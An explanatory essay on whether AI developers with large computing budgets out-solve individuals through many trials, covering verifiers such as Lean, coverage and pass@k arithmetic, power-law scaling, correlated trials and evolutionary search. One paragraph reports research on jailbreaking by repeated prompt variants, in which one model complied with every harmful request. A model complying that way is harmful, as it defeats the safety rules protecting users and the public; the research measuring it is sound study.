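# Can AI developers with large computing budgets out-solve individuals by trial and error?

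## What the claim says and what it assumes

Trial and error means proposing an answer to a problem, checking it, and trying again if it fails. For most of history, the number of tries depended on how many people worked on a problem and for how long. AI systems can now propose answers to hard questions in mathematics and programming, and often check them too, without a person at every step, so money can buy more tries. OpenAI's announcement *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and solved a famous problem about the flow of fluids.

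Cases like this suggest a general claim, that an organisation able to pay for very many AI attempts at a hard problem will out-solve individuals. This claim has two versions. The reach version is that organisations will solve problems individuals never would. The speed version is only that organisations will be sooner, perhaps much sooner, to solve problems individuals would also solve.

If every attempt has some fixed chance of success, however small, a person who keeps trying will eventually succeed, so "never" just means "not within a lifetime". Reach in the strict sense requires a problem on which the individual's attempts have no chance of success.

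In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) state that, for a fixed model, more computation produces more results and solves harder problems. They then ask whether the best researcher becomes the one with the largest computing budget.

### Models, agents and proof checkers

A model here is a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers. A developer sets these numbers by training the program on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks with feedback. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are fragments of text averaging roughly three quarters of a word. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and run in a loop so that it can act, check the result and act again. A swarm is a large group of agents working together.

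Inference compute is the computing used to run a model after training, and it grows with the number of tokens the model generates. A user can use it for one long attempt or for many parallel attempts. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's system for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, told Scientific American that her team had extended the model's thinking time to hours, with surprising gains. The claim about trial and error concerns inference compute, because one organisation can run the same model ten thousand times as much as another.

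A model can also produce many convincing wrong answers, so it matters a great deal how answers are checked. In mathematics, a program can do the checking. In the programming language Lean, a proof is written as code, and the computer confirms that each step follows logically from the earlier ones. The part of Lean that does this is deliberately small so that people can audit it. Gusev and Bernal Neira explain that a proof that passes and rests on no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker itself is wrong. Nobody has to trust the proof's author or even follow the argument. But the guarantee covers only the statement as someone wrote it in Lean, and Lean cannot check whether that statement matches what the mathematician had in mind.

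### One trial from start to finish

A trial is one attempt at a problem, which includes proposing an answer and checking it. One trial on the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to show in full.

The conjecture concerns rules that take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each rule has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then a second rule of the same kind can undo the first. Two different inputs could then never give the same output, because the second rule returns only one input for each output.

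The trial begins with a proposal. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a rule that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post. The rule takes in x, y and z. With u standing for 1 + xy, its three outputs are:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
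- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The rule disproves the conjecture if its determinant is constant and at least two inputs give the same output. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)* (2026) summarised the outcome as a determinant of −2 everywhere and three inputs that share one output. For example, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm by hand. The rule therefore cannot be undone, and the conjecture is false.

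The last step is to keep or discard the candidate rule. The proposer kept this one because its determinant was the same at every point. If it had varied, the proposer would have discarded the rule and tried another.

Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture took almost no effort. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* checks it with a short piece of algebra code, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) repeats the check in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Every trial has a proposer, the model or person that produces the candidate, and a verifier, which determines whether the candidate is right. The verifier may be a proof checker, a software test, a laboratory experiment or an expert. Trial and error looks most attractive when candidates are hard to produce but easy to verify,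 and the Jacobian conjecture is close to an ideal case.

### Who is the organisation beating, and with what?

To show that a large computing budget helps, an organisation has to be compared with an equipped individual, meaning one person with a publicly available model and a personal budget. Beating a person who works with pencil and paper shows that AI is good at the problem, but not whether the organisation's larger budget made a difference.

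Individuals equipped with AI tools can do a lot. Benn Stancil's essay *Brute intelligence* (2026) describes how Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder, disproved a conjecture by sending ChatGPT four messages, first telling it to make a breakthrough and then mostly telling it to keep going. Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers sharing ordinary subscriptions costing $800 a month, used agents to work on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks they had material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts. They have found no major error in the part they have checked, but they have not checked everything and expect some of it to fail review.

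More direct evidence comes from ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI obtained with an unreleased model in the summer of 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access. Alpöge works for a competitor, and a model had already shown that the ten problems were solvable, so they were an easier test than ten randomly chosen open problems. Still, if the figure is roughly right, OpenAI was a decade or more ahead of mathematicians without AI on those problems, but about a day ahead of a subscriber to a rival product on half of them. The claim can therefore be true of individuals working without AI and false of those who use it.

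An organisation that beats the equipped individual may have a budget advantage, a model advantage or both. A budget advantage comes from paying for more trials with the same model, and a model advantage comes from having a better model than the public can use. Developers routinely have a model advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Developers also get more trials for their money because, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, they pay what the computation costs, while customers pay the price charged for it. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had both advantages, since they ran on what Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called "an advanced model not available to the public".

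In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use social policy terms to make nearly the same distinction between the quality and quantity of agents someone can use. They argue that each can partly replace the other. Several limited agents may outperform one more advanced agent, particularly if they use different models, prompts or tools.

A developer's model advantage should not be confused with its budget advantage, because only the budget advantage involves trial and error. An organisation that wins because its model gets the answer on the first try has not won by trial and error. The model advantage also shrinks when the developer releases the model or a rival releases one as good, while the budget advantage lasts as long as the difference in money does.

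### Seven assumptions

The claim rests on seven assumptions, which people who make it seldom list:

1. The proposer can reach a solution at all. Its chance on a single trial may be tiny, but it is not zero.
2. Extra trials differ enough from the earlier ones to add something.
3. The work can go on in parallel, so that a thousand machines get through in a day what one machine would do in a thousand.
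4. The verifier can recognise a right answer when one turns up.
5. Each trial is cheap and quick.
6. Somebody has stated the problem in advance, clearly enough to tell success from failure.
7. Individuals cannot buy the same trials.

If all these assumptions hold, the conclusion follows with little further argument. The trials have a target because somebody has stated the problem. Each trial has some chance of success, and because the trials differ, the chance that at least one succeeds approaches certainty as their number grows. Low cost lets the organisation run many trials, and running them in parallel takes little time. The verifier then separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The organisation soon has a solution without having to be cleverer than anybody, while the individual, who can afford only a few trials, is probably still waiting for one.

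One assumption is that the proposer can reach a solution. If it cannot, perhaps because every solution needs an idea it cannot produce, a million trials will fail as surely as ten. A larger budget then gives the organisation no advantage in reach or speed, and the organisation can make progress only with a better proposer.

If the trials do not differ, the organisation pays repeatedly for much the same attempt. Sharp and colleagues cite work in which very similar agents produced overlapping output, so the returns from adding more agents could fall sharply. A larger budget then helps only until the trials start to repeat, and a modest budget may be enough to reach that point.

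When work can't be done in parallel, the speed advantage of a large computing budget suffers most. In some problems, each step must be finished before the next can begin, so 10,000 machines may be hardly faster than one. An organisation can still afford a longer or more expensive chain of steps than a person can, so part of the reach version of the claim holds.

Without a reliable verifier, the organisation may have a solution among its many candidates but cannot reliably identify it. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a mild form of this problem at a small scale. They estimate that fully reviewing what the agents wrote in a few weeks would take them months.

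When trials are expensive or slow, everyone can run fewer of them. If each trial is a clinical study lasting years, a large computing budget may help to choose better candidates, but it cannot make thousands of studies feasible. An organisation may well still have an advantage over individuals in such cases, but that advantage will come from its laboratories and access to patients.

Trial and error needs a stated problem, so a large computing budget gives developers an advantage only on questions that other people have already written down. That advantage matters in mathematics, which has long lists of such questions, but in many fields finding the question is a large part of the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the possibility that the organisations able to afford the most capable systems will also decide which questions those systems investigate.

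If individuals can buy the same trials, the organisation may lose its lead over those who use AI, even if the claim's other assumptions hold. Its lead over individuals without AI would not change.

That last assumption is mostly a matter of degree, since individuals can always buy some trials. Whether they can buy enough depends on how much computing the problem needs. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that in the first four weeks their subscriptions gave them more than $15,000 worth of usage at the prices developers charge per token. At that pace, a search worth $3 million would take them about fifteen years, if prices stayed the same and they had access to the right model. A search worth $1,000 would take two days. So a larger budget is decisive only for problems that cost more than an individual can afford but not more than an organisation can. How wide that range is, and how many interesting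 problems fall within it, are empirical questions whose answers change as prices fall.

### More proposals or better ones?

People who accept that AI systems are solving hard problems disagree about why. On the brute-force view, the systems succeed by making a very large number of attempts. Stancil offers an appealing version of this view, which he calls "brute intelligence". He describes something like a million scientists in a million laboratories working on the same question. An agent makes dozens or hundreds of educated guesses rather than random ones, tests them, adjusts, and tries again. Such a machine would need to be faster than today's mathematicians but not smarter, and Stancil asks, "if it's fast enough, what's the difference between that and smarter?"

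There is a good argument that speed can substitute for skill. Suppose one proposer is right once in a thousand trials and another once in ten. If the weaker one runs a hundred times as fast, both take the same time on average to produce a right answer. But this relies on the conditions listed above. It fails if the weaker proposer has no chance of being right, and it becomes less practical if checking takes a lot of work, because the weaker proposer sends the verifier about a hundred times as many wrong answers. Stancil accepts a limit of this sort and confines the idea to problems that one can work through and test "in a closed box".

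The opposing view is that the gains come from better proposals. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, wrote that the Jacobian counterexample was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force", a remark that Stancil himself quotes. Almost none of the vast number of possible rules have a constant determinant, so something must have steered the search. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a similar reaction to results that OpenAI published in October 2026. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and calls those solutions "deeply creative".

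The cost figures also indicate that OpenAI had a large advantage in its model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) puts the average result in the October release at roughly three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, a subscription that private customers can buy. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of the 372 results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) estimates from the nine problems with usable data that the computing for a successful solution cost about $110 on average, with the fluid-flow problem an outlier at $2.7 million. An equipped individual could have paid for most of this computing but could not have used the model, because OpenAI had not released it.

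Binder also found that AI results do not lean towards explicit counterexamples. They should if AI systems succeed mostly by trying many candidates, because counterexamples can be found by searching. Counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-studied problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

This is decent evidence that better proposals matter, but the number of attempts may matter too, and I wouldn't read too much into the phrase "a single agent".

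In three hours of thinking, the agent can try and drop many ideas before it writes anything down, so one run may contain a lot of trial and error.

A large budget also lets a developer try many different problems. When OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten summer results at under $2,000, Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems had cost as much without yielding a result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that for the October release OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, or nearly eleven per result, and gives a very rough guess of $100 to $1,000 of computing per result. If the failures cost as much as the successes, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A private person could have paid for a single attempt but would not have known beforehand which problems would be solved, and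 few people could have paid to try them all.

Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the number of attempts, because the model also differed from what an individual had. Measuring that effect requires holding the model fixed and varying only the number of attempts.

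## How much more trials buy

Suppose an individual can run ten trials at a problem and an organisation can run 10,000, both with the same model. The organisation's gain from its extra 9,990 trials depends mostly on the success rate p, the probability that a single trial gives a right answer to that problem.

### The chance of at least one success

A trial that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds on the next, two of them both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one trial succeeds. The chance of at least one success is therefore

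1 − (1 − p)^n

Picking out the right answer from the wrong ones is a separate problem, which Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) call the generation-verification gap in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*.

For three problems of very different difficulty, the formula gives these chances:

| Success rate per trial | Individual, 10 trials | Organisation, 10,000 trials |
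|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001% | 0.01% |

The organisation's large budget makes a real difference only on the problem of medium difficulty. On the easiest problem the extra trials add little, because the individual will probably succeed anyway and could raise their chance to 96% with 20 more trials. On the hardest, the organisation is a thousand times as likely to succeed as the individual, but both will almost surely fail.

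The organisation's advantage is therefore concentrated in a range of difficulty. On average, n trials produce n × p successes, so a budget starts to have a good chance of success once p is around 1/n. That threshold is about 1 in 10,000 for the organisation and about 1 in 10 for the individual, and the range lies between the two. Their chances of success differ by more than 50 percentage points when p is between roughly 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 15. The difference is largest when p is near 1 in 1,450, where the organisation succeeds 99.9% of the time and the individual 0.7%.

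The width of the band depends only on the ratio of the two budgets. If everyone can run a hundred times as many trials, the band moves to problems a hundred times harder but stays the same width.

The same arithmetic shows when a larger budget only saves time and when it lets an organisation solve a problem that an individual couldn't expect to solve in a lifetime. A 95% chance of success takes about 3/p trials, where p is the success rate per trial. Suppose the individual can pay for ten trials a month and the organisation for 10,000, which makes the organisation a thousand times as fast at any success rate. At a success rate of 1 in 100, the organisation needs about a day and the individual two and a half years. At 1 in 10,000, the organisation needs three months and the individual 250 years. At 1 in 100 million, even the organisation needs 2,500 years.

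### Ten thousand trials per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) held the model fixed and varied only the number of trials. They ran 10,000 trials per problem on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), competition problems stated in Lean (MiniF2F), and programming contests (CodeContests). A fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, asks for repairs to real software. Each trial there takes many steps, so they stopped at 250 per problem to save money.

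All trials at a problem started from the same prompt, with no information from other trials, and differed only because a language model picks each token partly at random. Brown and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one trial is right, even if no one can tell which. Other researchers call this pass@k, where k is the number of trials.

Coverage rose on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one trial each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one trial. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even for 2024, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH over 10,000 trials. Gemma-2B, another small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages themselves are out of date.

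An individual can afford enough trials to catch up with someone who has a better model but makes only one attempt per problem. Five trials per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite problems for $10.80 in total, while a single trial per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, solved 26.7% for $51.

Whether it was better to run more trials or use a better model depended on the task. With the same total computing, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always covered more. Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the number of trials on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the number of trials by the same factor. Models from the same family produced S-shaped curves with similar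 slopes, shifted sideways. Within a family, then, switching to a better model raises coverage as much as multiplying the number of trials by a roughly fixed factor.

### Why the gains slow down

The chance that every trial fails on a given problem shrinks exponentially with the number of trials. If each trial has a 1 in 10 chance of success, every 22 further trials cut the chance of total failure about tenfold, so it should be negligible long before 10,000 trials. Coverage, the share of a benchmark's problems solved by at least one trial, rises far more slowly because benchmarks mix easy problems with hard ones.

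*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports results on 441 hard geometry problems, where a single trial was right 24.2% of the time on average. If every problem had that success rate, 16 trials would cover 98.8% of them. They actually covered 68.9%, and the system's final answer was right only 38% of the time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that calculating coverage from the average success rate always overestimates it when problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems raise the average, but once one trial has solved them, further trials add nothing to coverage.

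Suppose there are five equally large groups of problems, with success rates per trial of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ten trials per problem solve most of the first group. A hundred solve nearly all of the first group and most of the second, and a thousand solve most of the third. Within each group, the number of unsolved problems falls exponentially as trials increase, but each tenfold increase in trials solves only about another fifth of all the problems.

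More generally, n trials solve most problems with a success rate well above 1/n and miss most of those well below it. The miss rate, which is the share of problems still unsolved, is therefore close to the share of problems with a success rate below 1/n. If that share is proportional to (1/n)^α for some positive number α, so is the miss rate:

miss rate ∝ n^(−α)

This is a power law, and α depends on how many very hard problems the collection contains. A small α means there are many, so extra trials improve results slowly.

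Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work this out exactly. Let f(p) be the density of problems at success rate p. The miss rate after n trials is the average of (1 − p)^n over all problems:

miss rate = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n f(p) dp

For large n, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which is almost zero unless p is about 1/n or smaller, so only the hardest problems still contribute to the miss rate. If f(p) is close to C p^(α−1) near zero, the integral is about C Γ(α) n^(−α), where Γ is the gamma function and C and Γ(α) are constants. For instance, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1 and the miss rate is exactly 1/(n + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the miss rate follows a power law in n, f(p) follows the matching power law near zero.

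With α = 0.3, a thousand times as many trials divide the share of problems missed by 1,000^0.3, or about eight. If the individual misses 40% of the problems with ten trials, the organisation misses 5% with 10,000. As Bay and Yearick point out, halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many trials, or about ten times as many here. Halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

An exponent of 0.3 is consistent with the measurements. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed Brown and colleagues' results for seven Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and found exponents from 0.194 for the smallest model to 0.370 for the largest. They fitted the curve to the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the miss rate only when misses are few, so the eightfold figure is a rough guide. In the geometry test, going from 8 to 16 trials reduced the misses from 39.7% to 31.1%, which corresponds to an exponent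 of about 0.35, although two points are weak evidence for a curve.

A better model can also make up for far fewer trials. In the fitted Pythia curves, the smallest model reaches about 26% coverage after 10,000 trials, while the largest, with about 170 times as many parameters, reaches it after about 20. An individual using the largest model would therefore reach the same coverage as an organisation making 500 times as many trials with the smallest.

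Failures don't always follow a power law as attempts increase. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many versions of a prompt until a model breaks its safety rules. For most models the failures followed a power law, but Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. Because no nearly impossible cases were left, its failures fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people build benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, avoiding problems that are too easy or too hard. People have already removed the problems they could solve from a list of open research problems, so its exponent could be much lower or higher than 0.3.

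### Trials that repeat the same mistake

The discussion so far assumes that trials are independent. If they share something that may be wrong, they tend to fail together, and each additional trial helps less.

Suppose that every trial follows the same plan, which has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, each trial has a 20% chance of success, and if not, none can succeed. Before anyone knows which, a single trial has a 10% chance, as in the easiest problem in the table. But ten trials have a 45% chance of at least one success, compared with 65% if the trials were independent, and 10,000 trials have a 50% chance, compared with nearly 100%. The extra 9,990 trials add about five percentage points. The organisation would do much better to draw up ten plans independently and give each a thousand trials, because there is a 99.9% chance that at least one plan is sound.

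Language models repeat themselves. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of 500 MATH problems. On the median problem, the 256 answers were only as varied as an even mix of about 13 different answers.

Repeated mistakes mostly don't undermine the formula, because it already takes them into account. A model that makes the same mistake nine times in ten has a success rate of at most 1 in 10 on that problem. Correlation does harm when the success rate on a problem differs between batches of trials, as it does when the trials in a batch share a plan. Bay and Yearick checked for this by comparing five separate batches on the same problems. Each problem's success rate hardly changed between batches, and they estimated the correlation at 0.0007, on a scale where 0 means independent trials and 1 means that all trials in a batch succeed or fail together.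 When they pooled all the problems, the correlation was 0.40, almost entirely because some problems are harder than others.

The assumption of independence therefore looks reasonable for fresh starts from one prompt, but the test used one small model on competition problems. Agents in a swarm that share instructions, notes or partial results have much more in common than fresh starts do, so their outcomes could be far more correlated.

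Training can also make a model's reasoning less varied, which lowers p on some problems while raising it on others. According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), several research groups have found that training on worked solutions, or with rewards for right answers, improves a model's results on a single trial but often lowers its coverage over many. Researchers commonly attribute the lower coverage to less varied reasoning.

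Training can raise a model's success rate on a single trial while lowering its coverage over many trials. Suppose a model solves one problem on 50% of trials and another on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%, because the model now rarely tries the unusual approach that the second problem needs. Average success on a single trial rises from 25.5% to 45%, but expected coverage after 256 trials falls from 96% to 51%. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve from 1 to 256 trials. An organisation planning thousands of trials may want a different model from the one that gives the public the best first answer.

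### Problems that no budget solves

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of trials. When a collection contains such problems, coverage levels off below 100%, and the shortfall is the share of problems the model cannot solve. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls these problems blind spots.

Blind spots may be rare in theory, because a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability. Brown and colleagues note that such a model would eventually cover everything, but this can take far too long to be useful. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model has a 1 in 10 chance of getting each one right, only one trial in 10^20 succeeds. At a billion trials a second, a success would take about 3,000 years on average. In practice, a problem is out of reach if the model's success rate is far below one in the largest number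 of trials anyone can pay for.

Whether trial and error can solve a problem depends on the model proposing solutions as well as on the problem. On CodeContests, all eight Pythia models failed on every problem, even with 10,000 trials each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little programming code in training. Gemma-2B, which is smaller than the largest Pythia models, solved some of the same problems. An individual using Gemma-2B could therefore have solved problems that an organisation using Pythia might not have solved even after multiplying its budget many times.

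A problem that a model can never solve is hard to tell from one that it solves very rarely. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that, in the data Brown and colleagues released, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 trials each. Yet 10,000 failures on a problem only make it unlikely that the success rate is above about 3 in 10,000. Some of the 87 might have a rate of 1 in 100,000, and somebody who made a million trials would probably solve those. Brown and colleagues mention that an earlier programming system, AlphaCode, was still improving at a million trials per problem. A flat coverage curve shows that more trials have stopped helping for the moment, but it doesn't measure how many of the remaining problems the model could never solve.

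### What a few trials cannot reveal

Running a few trials per problem is a poor way to predict what 10,000 would solve, because a few trials give almost no information about the hardest problems. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 will produce 16 failures in a row 98% of the time, so after 16 trials it looks nearly the same as an impossible one. Over 1,000 trials, the chance of solving it at least once is 63%.

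Singh and Singh used the 10,000-trial data to calculate which miss rates at 1,000 trials would be compatible with what somebody could learn from 16 trials per problem. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the compatible rates ranged from 0.003% to 7.6%, so the highest was more than 2,600 times the lowest. The actual rate was 3.1%. For the same model on CodeContests, they ranged from 50% to 78%, a factor of about 1.5.

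With 16 trials per problem, a test gives the share of problems with no successes, one success, and so on up to 16. Very different mixtures of difficulty can produce exactly the same shares, so testing more problems makes the shares more precise without showing which mixture produced them. More trials per problem do narrow the range, which shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH with 64 trials. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, however, and a real test with a hundred or so would leave more doubt.

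The usual workaround is to assume a shape for the curve, but the resulting predictions can be badly wrong. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a curve can be the sum of a part that falls quickly and a part that falls slowly. Suppose the miss rate after n trials is 0.9/n + 0.1/n^0.1. It drops from 100% after one trial to 17% after ten. A power law drawn through those two points predicts a miss rate of 0.08% at 10,000 trials, but the true figure is 4%, about 50 times higher. Most of the drop over the first ten trials comes from the quickly falling part, which is almost gone by 10,000 trials, leaving the slow part.

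Kazdan and colleagues propose a method that estimates how success rates vary across problems, assuming the rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves), and spends most of the trials on the hardest problems. Their forecasts, made from 10,000 trials in total, were much closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 trials per problem. But the forecasts still depend on the assumed family of curves. When Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to the GSM8K data, it understated the remaining failures at 1,000 trials by a factor of at least 85. Most of those failures came from a single unusually hard problem that the smooth curve didn't capture.

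A larger budget helps on the same problems that cause this uncertainty. Singh and Singh note that forecasting from n trials to k trials is most delicate for success rates between 1/k and 1/n, where somebody with k trials has the advantage over somebody with n. An individual who has failed ten times cannot tell whether the problem needs a thousand trials or a billion, and neither can the organisation until it has run many more.

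### When answers are better or worse

Many problems have a range of better and worse answers rather than a single right one. One chip design can be faster than another, and one schedule can be cheaper than another. On these problems, a larger budget improves the best answer found. How much it improves depends on how common exceptionally good answers are.

If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best answer improves very slowly as the number of trials grows. On average, the best of ten is 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains that for large n, the best answer grows roughly in line with √(2 log n). An organisation that runs 10,000 trials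 therefore gains about 2.3 standard deviations over an individual who runs ten. The individual could match that with ten trials from a model whose average answer is 2.3 standard deviations better, or from one with the same average but two and a half times the spread.

Setting a minimum standard turns such a problem back into one of success or failure. An answer at least three standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 740 trials. The organisation will almost certainly find one, while the individual has a 1.3% chance. An answer at least five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million trials, and even the organisation has only a 0.3% chance of finding one. The organisation again has a large advantage only within a band of difficulty, and that band covers a narrow range of quality.

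Extra trials help much more when the distribution of answer quality is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely good answers are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose that, at any level of quality, an answer ten times as good is a thousand times as rare. A thousand times as many trials then produce a best answer about ten times as good. The quality of the best answer grows as a power of the number of trials, here the cube root. Quality may instead have a hard limit. For example, no schedule can take less time than its longest task. Once the individual is close to such a limit, the organisation has almost nothing left to gain.

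All this assumes that the verifier scores answers accurately. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect verifier, the gains can slow or even reverse.

Economists have used the same mathematics to study research as a whole. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models research as a search in which each attempt draws a technique at random and counts as progress only if it beats the best so far. If all draws come from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the next draw after n attempts sets a new record with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. This is why steady progress needs ever more research, and why an organisation going from 10 trials to 10,000 can expect only about seven further improvements. These improvements shrink if the distribution is normal, but with a heavy tail of the kind just described, each is on average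 the same percentage gain. Kortum found that exponentially growing research produces exponential growth in productivity only if the distribution has such a tail.

Charles Jones reached a more hopeful conclusion about thin tails in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). He treats ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or not, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, and one new ingredient doubles the number. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so quickly that the quality of the best one can grow exponentially too, even if recipe quality is normally distributed.

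Applied to AI trials, Jones's model implies that ten new ingredients, or ideas, are worth about as much as a thousand times more trials, because they multiply the number of possible recipes by 2^10, or 1,024. But researchers in the model can evaluate every recipe that a new ingredient makes possible, whereas an AI developer has to pay for each trial. Forty ingredients allow about 1.1 trillion recipes, and trying them all at one cent per trial would cost $11 billion. A developer that cannot afford this gets the full benefit of a new ingredient only if the person who proposes it can tell which recipes are worth trying.

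## From blind attempts to organised search

A failed attempt is more useful if it shows where to try next. Herbert Simon, who studied problem solving in people and computers, gave the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) quotes his calculation. Someone who tries combinations blindly will need about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, they can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. Without the clicks, no computing budget would be large enough to make up the difference.

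The calculations so far have mostly assumed blind attempts, in which the result of one trial has no effect on the next. Most AI search systems carry some information from one trial to the next. Whether that information helps as much as a click depends on how informative the verifier's response is and how the system uses it.

### What a later trial gets from earlier ones

Suppose the task is to make a computer program run faster, and the verifier runs each new version and times it.

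Independent sampling is the blind method. The model starts from the original program every time, so all the trials can run at once.

In repeated revision, also called hill climbing or greedy search, the system gives the model the current program, its speed and any error message, and the model proposes a change. The system keeps the change if it makes the program faster and discards it otherwise, so each trial starts from the best version so far. But the search can get stuck on a version that every small change makes slower, even if a different design would be much faster.

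Beam search develops several versions of a program at once. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) uses a form in which the model proposes three changes to each surviving version and the system keeps at most the best 64 results. One program becomes three, then nine, then 27, then 81, at which point the system starts discarding versions. Tree search also keeps the branches it has stopped exploring, so it can return to an older version if the newer ones perform poorly.

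Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and chooses parents from it, usually favouring the better ones but not always taking the best. So a mediocre program can remain in the population long enough for a later program to use an idea from it. One prompt can also include several earlier programs for the model to combine.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, first published in 2023, showed that evolutionary search with a language model could produce new mathematics. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small models. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Part of that reduction comes from better models, which helped AlphaEvolve but not FunSearch, so it can't all be credited to better organisation.

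A person gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and a function that scores programs. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and usually the output from running them.
3. A model proposes replacements for particular lines of the parent.
4. The scoring function runs the changed program.
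5. The system adds promising programs to the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

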